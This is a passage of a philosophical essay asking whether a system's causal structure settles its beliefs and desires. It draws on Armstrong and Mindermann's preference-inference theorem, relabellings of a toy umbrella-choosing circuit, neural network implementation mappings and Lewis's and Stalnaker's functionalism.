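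The larger figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing most of a network and checking its output is a much looser test than Chalmers's, which applies to the whole system in all its states. Many of the 159 mappings also place the same program in different units, so they differ in where it runs, not in which program it is. But both programs passed the interchange test, and nobody had designed the network to run two. Shagrir had to choose his gates carefully to get this result, whereas here ordinary training produced it.

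As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the numbers fell, though using more than four gates made no further significant difference. This slightly supports the view that a brain, which does many things with the same cells, has fewer readings than a network with one job, but a brain is far larger than a network with six hidden units.

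### Prediction on new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem and keep their definition. They argue that if explaining a system means knowing how to control it, then any translation that passes the test gives all the control one could want. In their view, the theorem shows that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the two-pairs task. One part compares the first pair, and another computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. No part compares the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value. Whether they have the same value can therefore serve as the missing variable, and under this translation the circuit implements the obvious program. The interventions are awkward, because making the first pair count as "same" requires holding the first part at 1 and also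 rewiring the second part so that it responds only to the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit really runs the program. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

On their view, a good explanation predicts what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child does well at the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child is running the general program, we should expect the same success with arrows that point up or down. We have no reason to expect this if the program fits the child only under a contrived translation that someone worked out from the shapes and faces.

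Sutter and colleagues have some evidence for this test. When they trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, even the non-linear map failed on an untrained language model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map scored 100% and a linear map did fairly well. But much depends on what counts as a new case, because maps for random networks scored over 80% on unseen examples of the same kind as the training examples.

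The reply doesn't give functionalists what they need. If nearly every network that solves a task implements every program for it, functionalism is again very close to behaviourism. And if only the quality of the explanations distinguishes the programs, which one is running depends partly on what we want to predict. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and expect the right limits on maps to differ across kinds of system and task.

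### Linear maps and natural groupings

A functionalist could instead define implementation to allow only linear maps. This looks like the demand for natural groupings again, in mathematical form. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear maps, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

The limit is more than a convenience. Each unit in a typical network adds up weighted activations from the layer before it, so the next layer can directly use any value that can be read out linearly. This is the earlier test, applied to networks, of whether grouped states share a property that the next component responds to. The test depends on causes within the system, not on what looks similar to an observer, and we can check it by experiment.

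But the test doesn't always favour linear maps. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a pattern of activations stores which symbol it is and the pattern's size stores the symbol's position. A linear map would miss this code, even though the network uses it. The locust's neuron, which compresses its signals before adding them, is another reason not to assume that brains follow the linear rule. So the principled limit on maps is what the next component responds to, and researchers have to work out separately for each system which maps that allows.

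Even with this limit, Shagrir's gate P still has two programs, because each gate in a row of P gates responds to both cut-offs. If we copy a voltage from one run of the row into another, the result fits the AND program if we use one cut-off and the OR program if we use the other.

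## Once the causal structure is known, can its parts still be labelled in different ways?

Suppose researchers settle every dispute about cut-offs, groupings and maps, and agree on the one program a brain runs. For the umbrella chooser, this means agreeing on its thirteen cells, what each can hold, and the rule by which each changes. They would then have a diagram of thirteen boxes and the arrows between them, but nothing on it would be labelled "belief" or "desire" unless someone added those labels.

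Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, explained in *Learning human preferences* (2020) why nobody can infer a person's preferences from their policy. A commenter, Steven Byrnes, asked whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that turned a snapshot of the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied in another post with the same main title.

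### Behaviour, wiring and labels

The second post, also called *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers its policy, which for the umbrella chooser is to take the umbrella when the forecast is above 5/12. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, which here is the thirteen cells and their rules. Structured white-box knowledge adds what the parts mean, using tags such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

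Knowing one level completely does not tell us the next. Many algorithms produce the same policy, as the chooser and the threshold box do, and one can always add machinery that doesn't change the output. Armstrong thinks a preference for simple explanations works well for choosing among these algorithms. But he sees a similar gap between an algorithm and its tags, and he thinks simplicity does not close it. If a tag is only a name, any name can go on any part, and one of his diagrams has a module called "Tuna". Armstrong accepts that we should have a reason for calling something a belief, but says the difficulty is finding one.

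Armstrong considers a mild requirement: what the agent learns must change its beliefs and preferences, and both must feed the action selector. This excludes the tuna, but it allows a labelling in which the belief and the preference only pass information along and the selector contains everything else. Suppose the forecast reaches the umbrella chooser along two wires, one for each cell of register x. We can call the rain wire the belief, the dry wire the desire, and the rest of the circuit, including x and y, the selector. This labelling fits the requirement better than the ordinary one, in which no forecast ever changes the desires in y. Armstrong adds that such a labelling is simpler than a sensible one, since nobody has to specify where the modules begin and end.

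### Swapping belief and desire

A relabelling changes which parts or values count as belief, desire or planner, but leaves every physical cause and effect as it was. Some relabellings treat parts of the circuit as conduits, which leaves almost nothing for the words "belief" and "desire" to describe. Others keep the circuit's natural divisions and still give conflicting accounts of the mind.

The swap exchanges the roles of x and y. Now the 0.3 and 0.7 in register x are how much the woman cares about being comfortable in the rain and in the dry. Each number in table y, divided by 10, is the chance she gives an act of bringing her comfort in that weather. She thinks an umbrella has a 0.7 chance of keeping her comfortable in the rain and a 0.5 chance on a dry walk, when it is a nuisance to carry. Without one, she is sure to be uncomfortable in the rain and comfortable in the dry. Her expected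 comfort, weighted by how much she cares, is

- take: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56
- leave: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70

So she leaves the umbrella, and the circuit multiplies and adds just as before. These sums are expected utilities only if she has no doubt about the weather. We can suppose she expects both a wet spell and a dry spell on her walk, and cares more about her comfort in one than in the other.

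The swap works because a product is the same whichever factor we call the probability. Any table of utilities can also be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by adding the same amount to every number and then dividing them all by a large enough positive number. Neither step changes which sum is larger, as long as the two numbers in x add up to 1.

The readings differ on when she is wrong. Suppose x holds 0.4 and 0.6, so the circuit scores taking at 5.8 and leaving at 6.0, and she leaves the umbrella. Suppose also that umbrellas keep people comfortable on nine rainy walks in ten. On the swapped reading she has a false belief, because she put the chance at 0.7. With the correct figure of 0.9, taking would have scored 0.66 against 0.60 for leaving, so better information about umbrellas would have changed her decision. On the ordinary reading the 7 in table y is a taste, and no fact about umbrellas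 can show it to be false.

A functionalist may well object to the swap because it is odd for a weather forecast to set how much someone cares about comfort in the rain. But the objection depends on a view about what desires do, and the diagram doesn't contain one.

### Reversing every desire

In the sign flip, register x is still the belief that there is a 30% chance of rain, but the numbers in table y measure dislike. The woman most dislikes a dry walk without an umbrella (10) and doesn't mind getting wet (0). The selector is now a planner that always picks the act with the highest expected dislike. Taking the umbrella has an expected dislike of 5.6 and leaving it 7.0, so she leaves it.

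She always does what is best by her own standards on the ordinary reading, but never on the flipped reading, except at a forecast of exactly 5/12, where the two acts are equally bad. Her regret on the flipped reading is the gap between the two sums, which is 1.4 at a forecast of 0.3 and 5.8 at 0.9. A friend who accepted that reading and wanted to help would urge her to take an umbrella whenever she tried to leave without one.

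Most people find this reading absurd, but evolution does not rule it out. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal that loathed food and always did what it loathed most would eat as well as any other.

### A liking or an error

Now suppose an engineer adds a wire that raises the sum for "take" by 2 before it reaches the selector. At a forecast of 0.3, taking scores 7.6 and leaving 7.0, so the circuit answers "take". Two accounts of the extra wire agree about every cause and effect:

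- The woman likes having an umbrella with her, whatever the weather, and this is worth 2 to her. Taking it was the right decision.
- Her desires are the numbers in table y and nothing else. The wire is a fault in her planning that favours a default. Taking the umbrella was worth only 5.6 to her, so the mistake cost her 1.4.

With the extra wire, she takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.25, instead of about 0.42. When the chance is between those two figures, the accounts disagree about whether she chooses well. Outside that range they agree, because the bonus doesn't change her decision.

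Psychologists face a similar choice over anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines someone whose bids for chocolate move towards a random number that an announcer has just mentioned. Either the bidder has an anchoring bias, or the bidder is fully rational and enjoys naming prices close to numbers heard recently. Armstrong then adds a bias towards chocolate described as "sweet" and against chocolate described as "sour". A bidder who prefers dark chocolate but has this bias can bid exactly like an unbiased bidder who prefers milk chocolate. He lists six pairings of preferences and biases that all produce the same bids.

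An experimenter might let the bidder choose the number that the announcer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming prices near that number would choose a low one, to enjoy paying less. A biased bidder who knew about anchoring would choose the price they meant to bid anyway, to remove the effect. Even so, we can explain the second choice as rational by supposing that the bidder also likes naming their real valuation when asked. Armstrong thinks this explanation sounds strained because we already assume a lot about people, for example that they treat money as money and regard a random number as irrelevant. He accepts those assumptions, but points out that we don't learn them from the bids.

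The causal structure also gives a clue to how its parts should be labelled, since it shows where an influence enters. *Anchoring vs Taste* uses a model in which a taste for nuts passes through one part of the system before it affects the price, while the anchoring number affects the price by another route. On that basis, it counts the taste for nuts as a preference and the number as a bias. It also describes a non-human agent that behaves the same way but has different internal routes, so the two labels are swapped.

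This test would count the extra wire in the umbrella chooser as a planning error, because the 2 it adds bypasses table y. If the engineer had instead raised the "take" row of the table from 7 and 5 to 9 and 7, the test would count the 2 as a desire. The two circuits give the same sums for every forecast. An observer can discover which one the engineer built, but to call the 2 an error, the observer still needs an argument that a liking must go through the table. A brain could store some of its likings in the table and add others afterwards.

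### Any desire fits any behaviour

The three relabellings belong to one small circuit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result about policies. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p turns R into π, so that the pair (p, R) fits the policy:

for all π and all R, there is a p such that p(R) = π

The proof uses a planner p that ignores its input and always returns the policy π. So an observer can say that the umbrella chooser's owner wants only to get soaked, and that she takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 5/12, whatever she wants.

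A theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents with unreliable information about their rewards also applies to anyone trying to help a person whose reward function is unknown. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible. For example, suppose the helper chooses between two acts with rewards between −1 and 1. If one act is worth 1 and the other −1, tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and the greatest possible is 2. Knowing the person's policy perfectly doesn't improve this guarantee, since every reward function is still compatible with that policy.

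Theorems of this kind usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones, the principle known as Occam's razor. The main contribution of the paper is an argument that this does not help here. It starts from three degenerate pairs, meaning pairs that fit the policy perfectly but explain nothing:

- (p_π, 0): an indifferent planner follows the policy whatever the rewards, and every reward is 0. She wants nothing.
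- (p_g, R_π): the reward is 1 for whatever act the policy picks and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner takes the act with the highest immediate reward. She wants to do exactly what she does.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the reward is −1 for whatever act the policy picks and 0 for any other, and an anti-greedy planner takes the act with the lowest. She hates everything she does and does it anyway.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Given any pair that fits, a short routine recovers the policy by applying p to R. Given the policy, another short routine builds each degenerate pair. If the routines have lengths a and b, then for every pair that fits,

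K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

So no pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The lengths a and b depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could represent the correct pair with a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which such routines are short.

The sign flip also generalises. If (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as its negative. The two pairs differ by two minus signs, so they have nearly the same complexity.

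Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it also fails, because we can divide the possible situations into two groups, use the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other, and split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

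### Is the sensible pair the simplest?

These results show that some bad pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but not that the sensible pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they support this informally. A sensible account of a person has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even in one person over time, so a sensible pair seems to involve many choices that the policy doesn't determine.

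One critic replies that a sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. A degenerate pair has to contain the policy in some form, so if the shortest way to write the policy is "apply these biases to these desires", the degenerate pair contains the sensible one and is slightly longer. The critic adds that the same argument would imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws together with initial conditions, but we could instead invent a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and lists every event.

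The critic is right that the paper leaves this possibility open. Desires often shorten a description. Suppose someone ranks twenty possible holidays and always chooses the higher-ranked one when offered two. The ranking is much shorter than a list of their answers to all 190 possible choices. For a system that makes only one kind of decision, the advantage disappears. The threshold 5/12 describes the umbrella chooser's policy in a few symbols, whereas the ordinary reading needs four utilities and some arithmetic. A person's life is more like the holiday case, but people depart from their rankings in many ways. Nobody knows how short the best description of a whole human policy is, or whether it contains anything we would call desires.

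*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so anyone who infers them must get the extra information from another source. A critic would say this confuses containing more facts with taking longer to write down. A short program can settle a great many facts, and the laws of physics settle what would have happened in experiments nobody ran.

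The critic's reply is much weaker against reversed desires. In physics we can ignore variants with two needless minus signs, because a search for the shortest theory will not normally stop at one. But the flipped reading of the umbrella chooser has no needless minus signs. Table y holds the same four numbers, labelled "dislike" instead of "like", and the planner picks the worst act instead of the best. In most programming languages, finding the smallest number in a list takes as many symbols as finding the largest. Even if one version were a symbol shorter, that would be a poor reason for deciding whether a woman enjoys dry walks or dreads them.

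### Which pairs survive inside the circuit

The theorem assumes that the observer knows only a policy. Armstrong sometimes writes as if that were no limitation. He supposes that we have observed someone thoroughly, "including their internal brain wiring", and so know the person's policy, and he says there is then nothing more to learn. But the wiring also shows what the circuit would do with any table an engineer might write into y, whereas the policy shows only what the planner does with the desires the person actually has.

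This excludes most of the pairs that Theorem 1 allows. One of them is the woman who wants only to get soaked and whose planner ignores her wants. For the wiring to match, some part of the circuit would have to hold this desire without affecting the answer. The umbrella chooser has no such part, since each of its thirteen cells can change the answer in some situation. Table y cannot hold the desire either, provided that the same charge stands for the same amount of liking in every cell. Once we decide that y holds likes on a single scale, the planner is fixed too. It picks the act with the higher expected utility, and an engineer can check this by changing the numbers.

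The degenerate pairs do survive, if we redraw the boundaries between the parts. In the conduit labelling, which Armstrong says almost exactly matches the indifferent planner, everything that matters belongs to the selector. For the greedy planner we do the opposite and let the preferences expand until the selector is a small appendage. Suppose a motor lifts the umbrella when the answer cell holds "take". We can count the answer cell, and everything that leads to it, as the woman's desire to do one thing or the other, and the motor as a planner that gives her what she wants. These labellings of the same circuit all agree with every experiment on its cells:

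| Reading | Belief | Desire | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | x | y, as likes | picks the best act |
| Swap | y, divided by 10 | x | picks the best act |
| Sign flip | x | y, as dislikes | picks the worst act |
| Indifferent planner | the rain wire | the dry wire | everything else |
| Greedy planner | none | everything up to the answer, as likes | the motor, doing what she likes |
| Anti-greedy planner | none | everything up to the answer, as dislikes | the motor, doing what she dislikes |

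So the wiring reduces an unlimited choice of desires to a short list for this circuit, but the list still includes complete opposites.

Armstrong has an even simpler example of a machine whose whole algorithm we know. It presses button A until someone else presses button X, then presses B until X is pressed again, when it goes back to A. Perhaps the machine wants to press A, and X is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press B, and X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. The example shows that an algorithm can leave open what a machine wants. But this machine stores nothing that looks like a goal, so one could reasonably answer that it has no desires at all. It is harder to say this about the umbrella chooser.

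Looking inside an agent does help in richer cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a confident bet from Bob while holding a strong hand that only one possible hand of his could beat. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Both call in this hand, but the code seems to show that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this inference depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest. Even if they do, the second program would also fit an Alice who wants money and always does whatever is least likely to get it.

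*Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts that such an Alice is possible, and says only that she is not human according to our models of what being human means. People make similar assumptions about one another. They agree, for instance, that drunkenness impairs judgement. Armstrong hopes to extract these assumptions and use them to learn what people value. He calls them normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake and do not follow from observation alone.

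### Modules, and desires that are not parts

One objection from commenters on *Learning human preferences* concerns labelling parts at all. They argue that marking the boundaries between modules takes little information and usually makes the whole description shorter. In ice hockey, for example, the teams change ends for the second period. If we describe each team as wanting to get the puck into the opponents' goal, we only have to change which goal that is, whereas a description that left out what the teams want would have to start again.

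This is a good argument against labellings that dissolve every boundary, like the conduits. It supports keeping apart whatever can change separately, as x and y can, but gives no reason to call one of them the belief rather than the other. A team that hated scoring and always did what it hated would change ends just as neatly. Armstrong answers that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't be the one that separates preferences from everything else. He suspects that separating out preferences looks simple to us because we already have a theory of mind, the ability to see others as having beliefs and desires, though he accepts that the question needs empirical work.

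In the optimistic scenario of his earlier post, a learning system needs only a few labelled examples of biases and preferences to find the right categories, and can then use everything people have written about their minds. In the pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise, because preferences and biases use much of the same machinery. Moral ideas of purity, for example, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Books on psychology would then be little help, since a system without the right categories would treat them as more behaviour to predict.

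The other objection is that preferences may not be a part of the system. An onlooker might calculate them from several parts, using a function that the system never runs. The threshold box, for example, stores only the number 5/12. An onlooker who assumes that its owner maximises expected utility can work out that being caught in the rain without an umbrella matters 7/5 as much to her as carrying one in the dry, since (1 − 5/12) ÷ 5/12 = 7/5, but the box neither calculates nor stores that ratio.

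A desire could be real without being a part of the causal structure. The arrangement of a chair's matter fixes where its centre of gravity is, even though that point may lie in the empty space between its legs. Physics gives us the rule for finding a centre of gravity, but it is not clear what gives us the rule for finding desires. An onlooker who assumes that the owner always picks the worst act gets 7/5 from the same formula and concludes that she enjoys getting wet. Armstrong agrees that preferences are our interpretation of the system, and suggests that one interpretation might still prove natural once we work out what we mean by a preference.

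A brain also contains other people's desires, in a sense. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out that imagining what a friend would do may involve running a small model of the friend, with its own beliefs and its own marks of good and bad. Suppose a shopkeeper's brain contains a copy of the umbrella chooser and uses it to predict which customers will want umbrellas. The copy has the same cells and rules as the original, but the numbers in its table y are the customer's preferences, and the shopkeeper may dislike umbrellas. To tell whose desires they are, an observer has to look at how the rest of the brain uses the copy's output.

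## Do the causal roles of belief and desire pick out one labelling?

A functionalist can object to swapping the labels on register x and table y. On their view, "belief" and "desire" each mean whatever plays a certain causal role, so if only one part of the circuit plays the role of belief, only that part is the belief.

### Names for whoever fits the story

The philosopher David Lewis worked out this reply in detail in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He imagines a detective who tells the guests in a country house how X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. The guests have never heard these names before, but they learn that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Suppose they then find that the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other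 three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, because this follows from what "X" meant in the story.

The story loses very little if we replace its names with variables and begin "There exist X, Y and Z such that ...". Lewis calls this version the Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher F. P. Ramsey. He calls any set of people or things that makes it true a realisation of the story. He treats common-sense psychology as a story of the same kind, made up of platitudes about the causal relations among what people sense, their mental states and what they do. Everyone knows these platitudes and knows that everyone else does. "Belief" and "desire" name whatever makes most of them true.

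A labelling of the umbrella chooser is then a proposed realisation. T(b, d) stands for the platitudes, with b as the belief and d as the desire. If T contains only the platitude "b and d together produce actions", T(x, y) and T(y, x) are both true, because x and y together produce the answer. If we add "evidence changes b and leaves d alone", T(x, y) is still true but T(y, x) is false, because a forecast changes only x.

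Two realisations would be a serious problem for Lewis. If the detective's story also fitted Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis would say that the story was false and that "X" named nobody, because nobody is the sole occupant of a role that two people occupy. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argues that scientists can reasonably hope to avoid this. A theory needs to have only one realisation in our world, even if it could have two in some imaginary world. Adding claims to a theory makes it less likely that two things will fit it, but more likely that nothing will.

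Lewis also allows for mistakes in the story. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the names still refer to the people who fit the story best, as long as they fit it well enough and nobody else fits it equally well.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his physical history, the state of every particle in him, and which of his states would have caused which others. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could find out.

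He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation must more or less satisfy. Four of them concern Karl's language. The other two deal directly with beliefs and desires:

- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the movements his body makes. In terms of decision theory, no alternative should have a higher expected utility than what he does.
- **Charity.** Karl should believe what he ought to believe and want what he ought to want. By this Lewis means roughly what we would believe and want in his place.

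Lewis answers the complaint that Charity relies on our own opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" In his more exact version of the principle, the same method of reasoning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. The same basic values should yield our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's given his. So Karl can be wrong if his evidence misled him. The match need only be approximate, because Karl's upbringing may, for example, have taught him to like raw eel.

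Lewis lets the zero and unit of desire be arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If we double every number in table y and add 3, the score for taking the umbrella goes from 5.6 to 14.2 and the score for leaving it goes from 7.0 to 17.0, but the desires are the same. The sign flip does change the desires, because multiplying by −1 reverses which outcome she wants more.

### Why actions are not enough

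The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together in his book *Inquiry* (1984), which Stanley discusses in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

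The definitions of belief and desire each mention the other state, so a person's actions constrain only the two together. An onlooker can calculate from the threshold box that being caught in the rain matters 7/5 as much to its owner as carrying an umbrella in the dry, but only by assuming that she takes forecasts at face value. If she instead thinks forecasters exaggerate and halves every figure, she takes the umbrella when she puts the chance of rain above 5/24, and the ratio becomes (1 − 5/24) ÷ 5/24 = 19/5. She would act the same on every forecast in either case.

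Stalnaker's second condition concerns what causes a belief. He compares beliefs to tree rings. Under optimal conditions, a tree has ten rings only if it is ten years old, and because it is, so the rings indicate its age. He suggests that we believe that P when we are in a state that, under optimal conditions, we would be in only if P were true, and because P, or something that entails P, was true. In his view, these causes give the state a determinate content, and its connection with action, through desire, makes it a belief rather than some other kind of representation.

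On this account, what the box's owner believes depends on what puts her in her present state. If under optimal conditions she is in that state only when the chance of rain is 30%, then she believes that the chance is 30%, and we can use that belief to work out how much she minds getting wet. But the result depends heavily on which conditions count as optimal. A woman who halves accurate forecasts may be in poor conditions for forming beliefs, or she may have good reason to distrust forecasters. We can't define optimal conditions as those in which people believe the truth, because that would use belief to explain belief. The philosopher Barry Loewer, whom Stanley quotes, requires theories of this kind to specify the conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings.

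### Three tests for a labelling

These roles suggest three tests that we can apply to any labelling:

- **The evidence test:** evidence changes beliefs and not desires.
- **The speed test:** desires change more slowly than beliefs.
- **The satisfaction test:** actions tend to satisfy desires if beliefs are true.

The evidence and satisfaction tests are causal versions of an old idea that philosophers call direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire. The speed test is one of Armstrong's suggestions for ruling out bad labellings. Under this test, observations should affect a preference module much less than a belief module, or at least much more slowly.

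The three tests give these verdicts on the readings of the umbrella chooser:

| Reading | Evidence | Speed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pass | pass | pass |
| Swap | fail | fail | pass |
| Sign flip | pass | pass | fail |
| Indifferent planner | fail | fail | no clear desire to satisfy |
| Greedy planner | fail | no beliefs to compare | pass |
| Anti-greedy planner | fail | no beliefs to compare | fail |
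| Extra wire as a liking | pass | pass | pass |
| Extra wire as an error | pass | pass | pass |

The three planners made by redrawing the boundaries all fail the evidence test, because in each, something labelled a desire changes with every forecast. In the indifferent planner this is the dry wire, and in the other two it is everything up to the answer. So the tests rule out the labellings that leave "belief" and "desire" with almost nothing to describe.

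#### The swap and hunger

On the swapped reading, a new forecast changes what the woman cares about (register x), while no news changes her beliefs about umbrellas (table y). If the eleven possible forecasts are equally likely, each one gives x about 3.5 bits of information and y none. The swapped reading therefore fails both the evidence test and the speed test.

But some desires do respond to what people sense. The smell of bread makes people hungry, and hunger may come and go several times a day, while a belief that Paris is in France can last a lifetime. A defender of the swap can say that a forecast of rain is a similar cue, which makes the woman care more about comfort in the rain, and that her beliefs about umbrellas are general ones that people seldom revise. The circuit has only one kind of input, and nothing in the wiring determines whether that input is evidence or a cue.

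The functionalist can answer by comparing the values in the rain cell of x with how often it rains. If the forecasts are good, it rains on about three in ten of the days when the cell holds 0.3, and on about eight in ten of the days when it holds 0.8. A belief about the chance of rain ought to match the weather like this, but a degree of caring need not, so on the swapped reading the match needs further explanation. An animal might have evolved to care about shelter in proportion to the chance of rain, as a simpler substitute for having beliefs about the weather. Such an animal would be strange but possible, so the evidence test excludes the swap only if we also assume that the woman's caring is not driven by cues in this way.

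#### The sign flip and loathing

The sign flip passes the evidence and speed tests, because dislikes can be as stable as likes and as unaffected by forecasts, but it fails the satisfaction test. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 0.3 on each of a hundred days. The woman leaves her umbrella at home every time, and if her belief is true, she has about seventy dry walks without it. On the flipped reading, she dislikes such walks more than anything else. But on Stalnaker's definition, to desire something is to act in ways that tend to bring it about if one's beliefs are true, so the flipped reading labels her strongest desire a dislike.

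Rationalization also excludes the flip, since under it the woman would be doing what had the lowest expected utility. Charity counts against it too, because few people want most of all to be soaked.

A functionalist would also deny that an animal could loathe food and still always seek it out, because an animal that seeks food whenever its other needs allow wants food. Someone who thinks of loathing as a feeling may reply that an animal could have that feeling about everything it pursues. This is a real disagreement about experience, but it doesn't support the claim that the animal's desires are reversed in the sense that explains action.

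The sign flip still passes two of the three tests, and Lewis requires only that most of the platitudes be true. If every test counted equally, the flip might qualify as an imperfect realisation. It is ruled out only because the ordinary reading passes all three, and Lewis gives the names to whatever fits best.

#### The extra wire

The wire that adds 2 to the score for "take" is harder to classify. It does not respond to forecasts and never changes, so neither the evidence test nor the speed test settles whether to count it as a liking or an error.

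If the wire is a liking, the woman always does what is best by her own standards. If it is an error, she goes wrong at only two of the eleven possible forecasts. Taking the umbrella loses her 1.4 at a forecast of 0.3 and 0.2 at a forecast of 0.4. Her average loss over all eleven is less than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 10. So on both accounts, her actions clearly *tend* to satisfy her desires.

We could make the satisfaction test stricter by requiring that she always do what has the highest expected utility. The test would then favour the liking, but it would also favour every other supposed liking. If a fault jammed the selector on "take", we would have to say that she had acquired an overwhelming love of umbrellas. The stricter test would imply that nobody could ever make a mistake in acting on their desires, which is surely false. Lewis avoids this by saying that his principles hold "for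 the most part, more or less".

Charity doesn't pick out one labelling either. Some people feel better with an umbrella in their bag on a fine day, and others find it a nuisance. An interpreter who feels better carrying one would have some reason to see a liking where an interpreter who finds it a nuisance sees an error.

### When two interpretations tie

Lewis expected some cases like this. When no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. We can say that the thief wants to steal, which makes sense of the stealing, or that the thief doesn't want to and can't stop, which makes better sense of the shame. Lewis thought it hard to deny that such indeterminacy exists.

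Lewis refused to accept that two different interpretations might each satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and it is more an expression of confidence than an argument. The missing constraint would have to be a piece of common sense, because he thought that bringing in specialist findings would change the subject from belief and desire. To settle the case of the extra wire, his defenders would need a platitude about likings and errors. For example, people often try to correct their errors once they notice them, but don't usually try to correct their likings. That may help with people, but the umbrella chooser has no part that reviews its own decisions.

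Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, is more tolerant of ties. If several interpretations of Karl beat all the others but conflict with one another, his attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. We may then credit him only with the attitudes on which they agree or, more daringly, with all the attitudes that any of them assigns. For the woman with the extra wire, the tied interpretations agree on everything except the 2. On the cautious policy, she prefers a dry walk without an umbrella to a dry walk with one as far as table y goes, and there is no fact about whether she also likes umbrellas for their own sake. This seems sensible, and it is much less drastic than Lewis's earlier view that the words name nothing when two candidates tie.

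In the postscripts, Lewis also stops considering Karl alone and says we should interpret him as a member of his kind. He gives the example of a calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17. If a factory defect stops this state from having its usual effects in one calculator, we still say that the number is in the register, because of what the state does in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that plays the role of wanting fame in most people, even if it does not play that role in him.

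If so, a brain's own causal structure does not entirely settle its owner's beliefs and desires. Suppose table y plays the role of desire in a thousand umbrella choosers, but a broken connection in one of them stops y from affecting the answer. That circuit has no desires in y if we consider it alone, but as a member of its kind it may have the usual desires and be unable to act on them. Lewis concedes that we can't always say which kind matters, because a person belongs to many wider and narrower kinds. But he thinks the dependence on others is limited, since exceptions are rare by definition.

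### What the surroundings decide

A person's surroundings also affect what their beliefs are about. Lewis takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke about a Frenchman, Pierre, who has heard that a city called Londres is pretty. The city is London, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. If the name had referred to Bristol instead, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, although nothing in his head would have been different. Lewis's principles concern what stays the same in both cases, which he calls belief in a narrowly psychological sense.

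Chalmers similarly includes the right relation to the surroundings among his conditions for belief. Stalnaker puts more weight on the surroundings. According to *Stalnaker against internalism*, he thinks two people could be exact internal duplicates and still differ in their beliefs and desires because they are causally related to different things.

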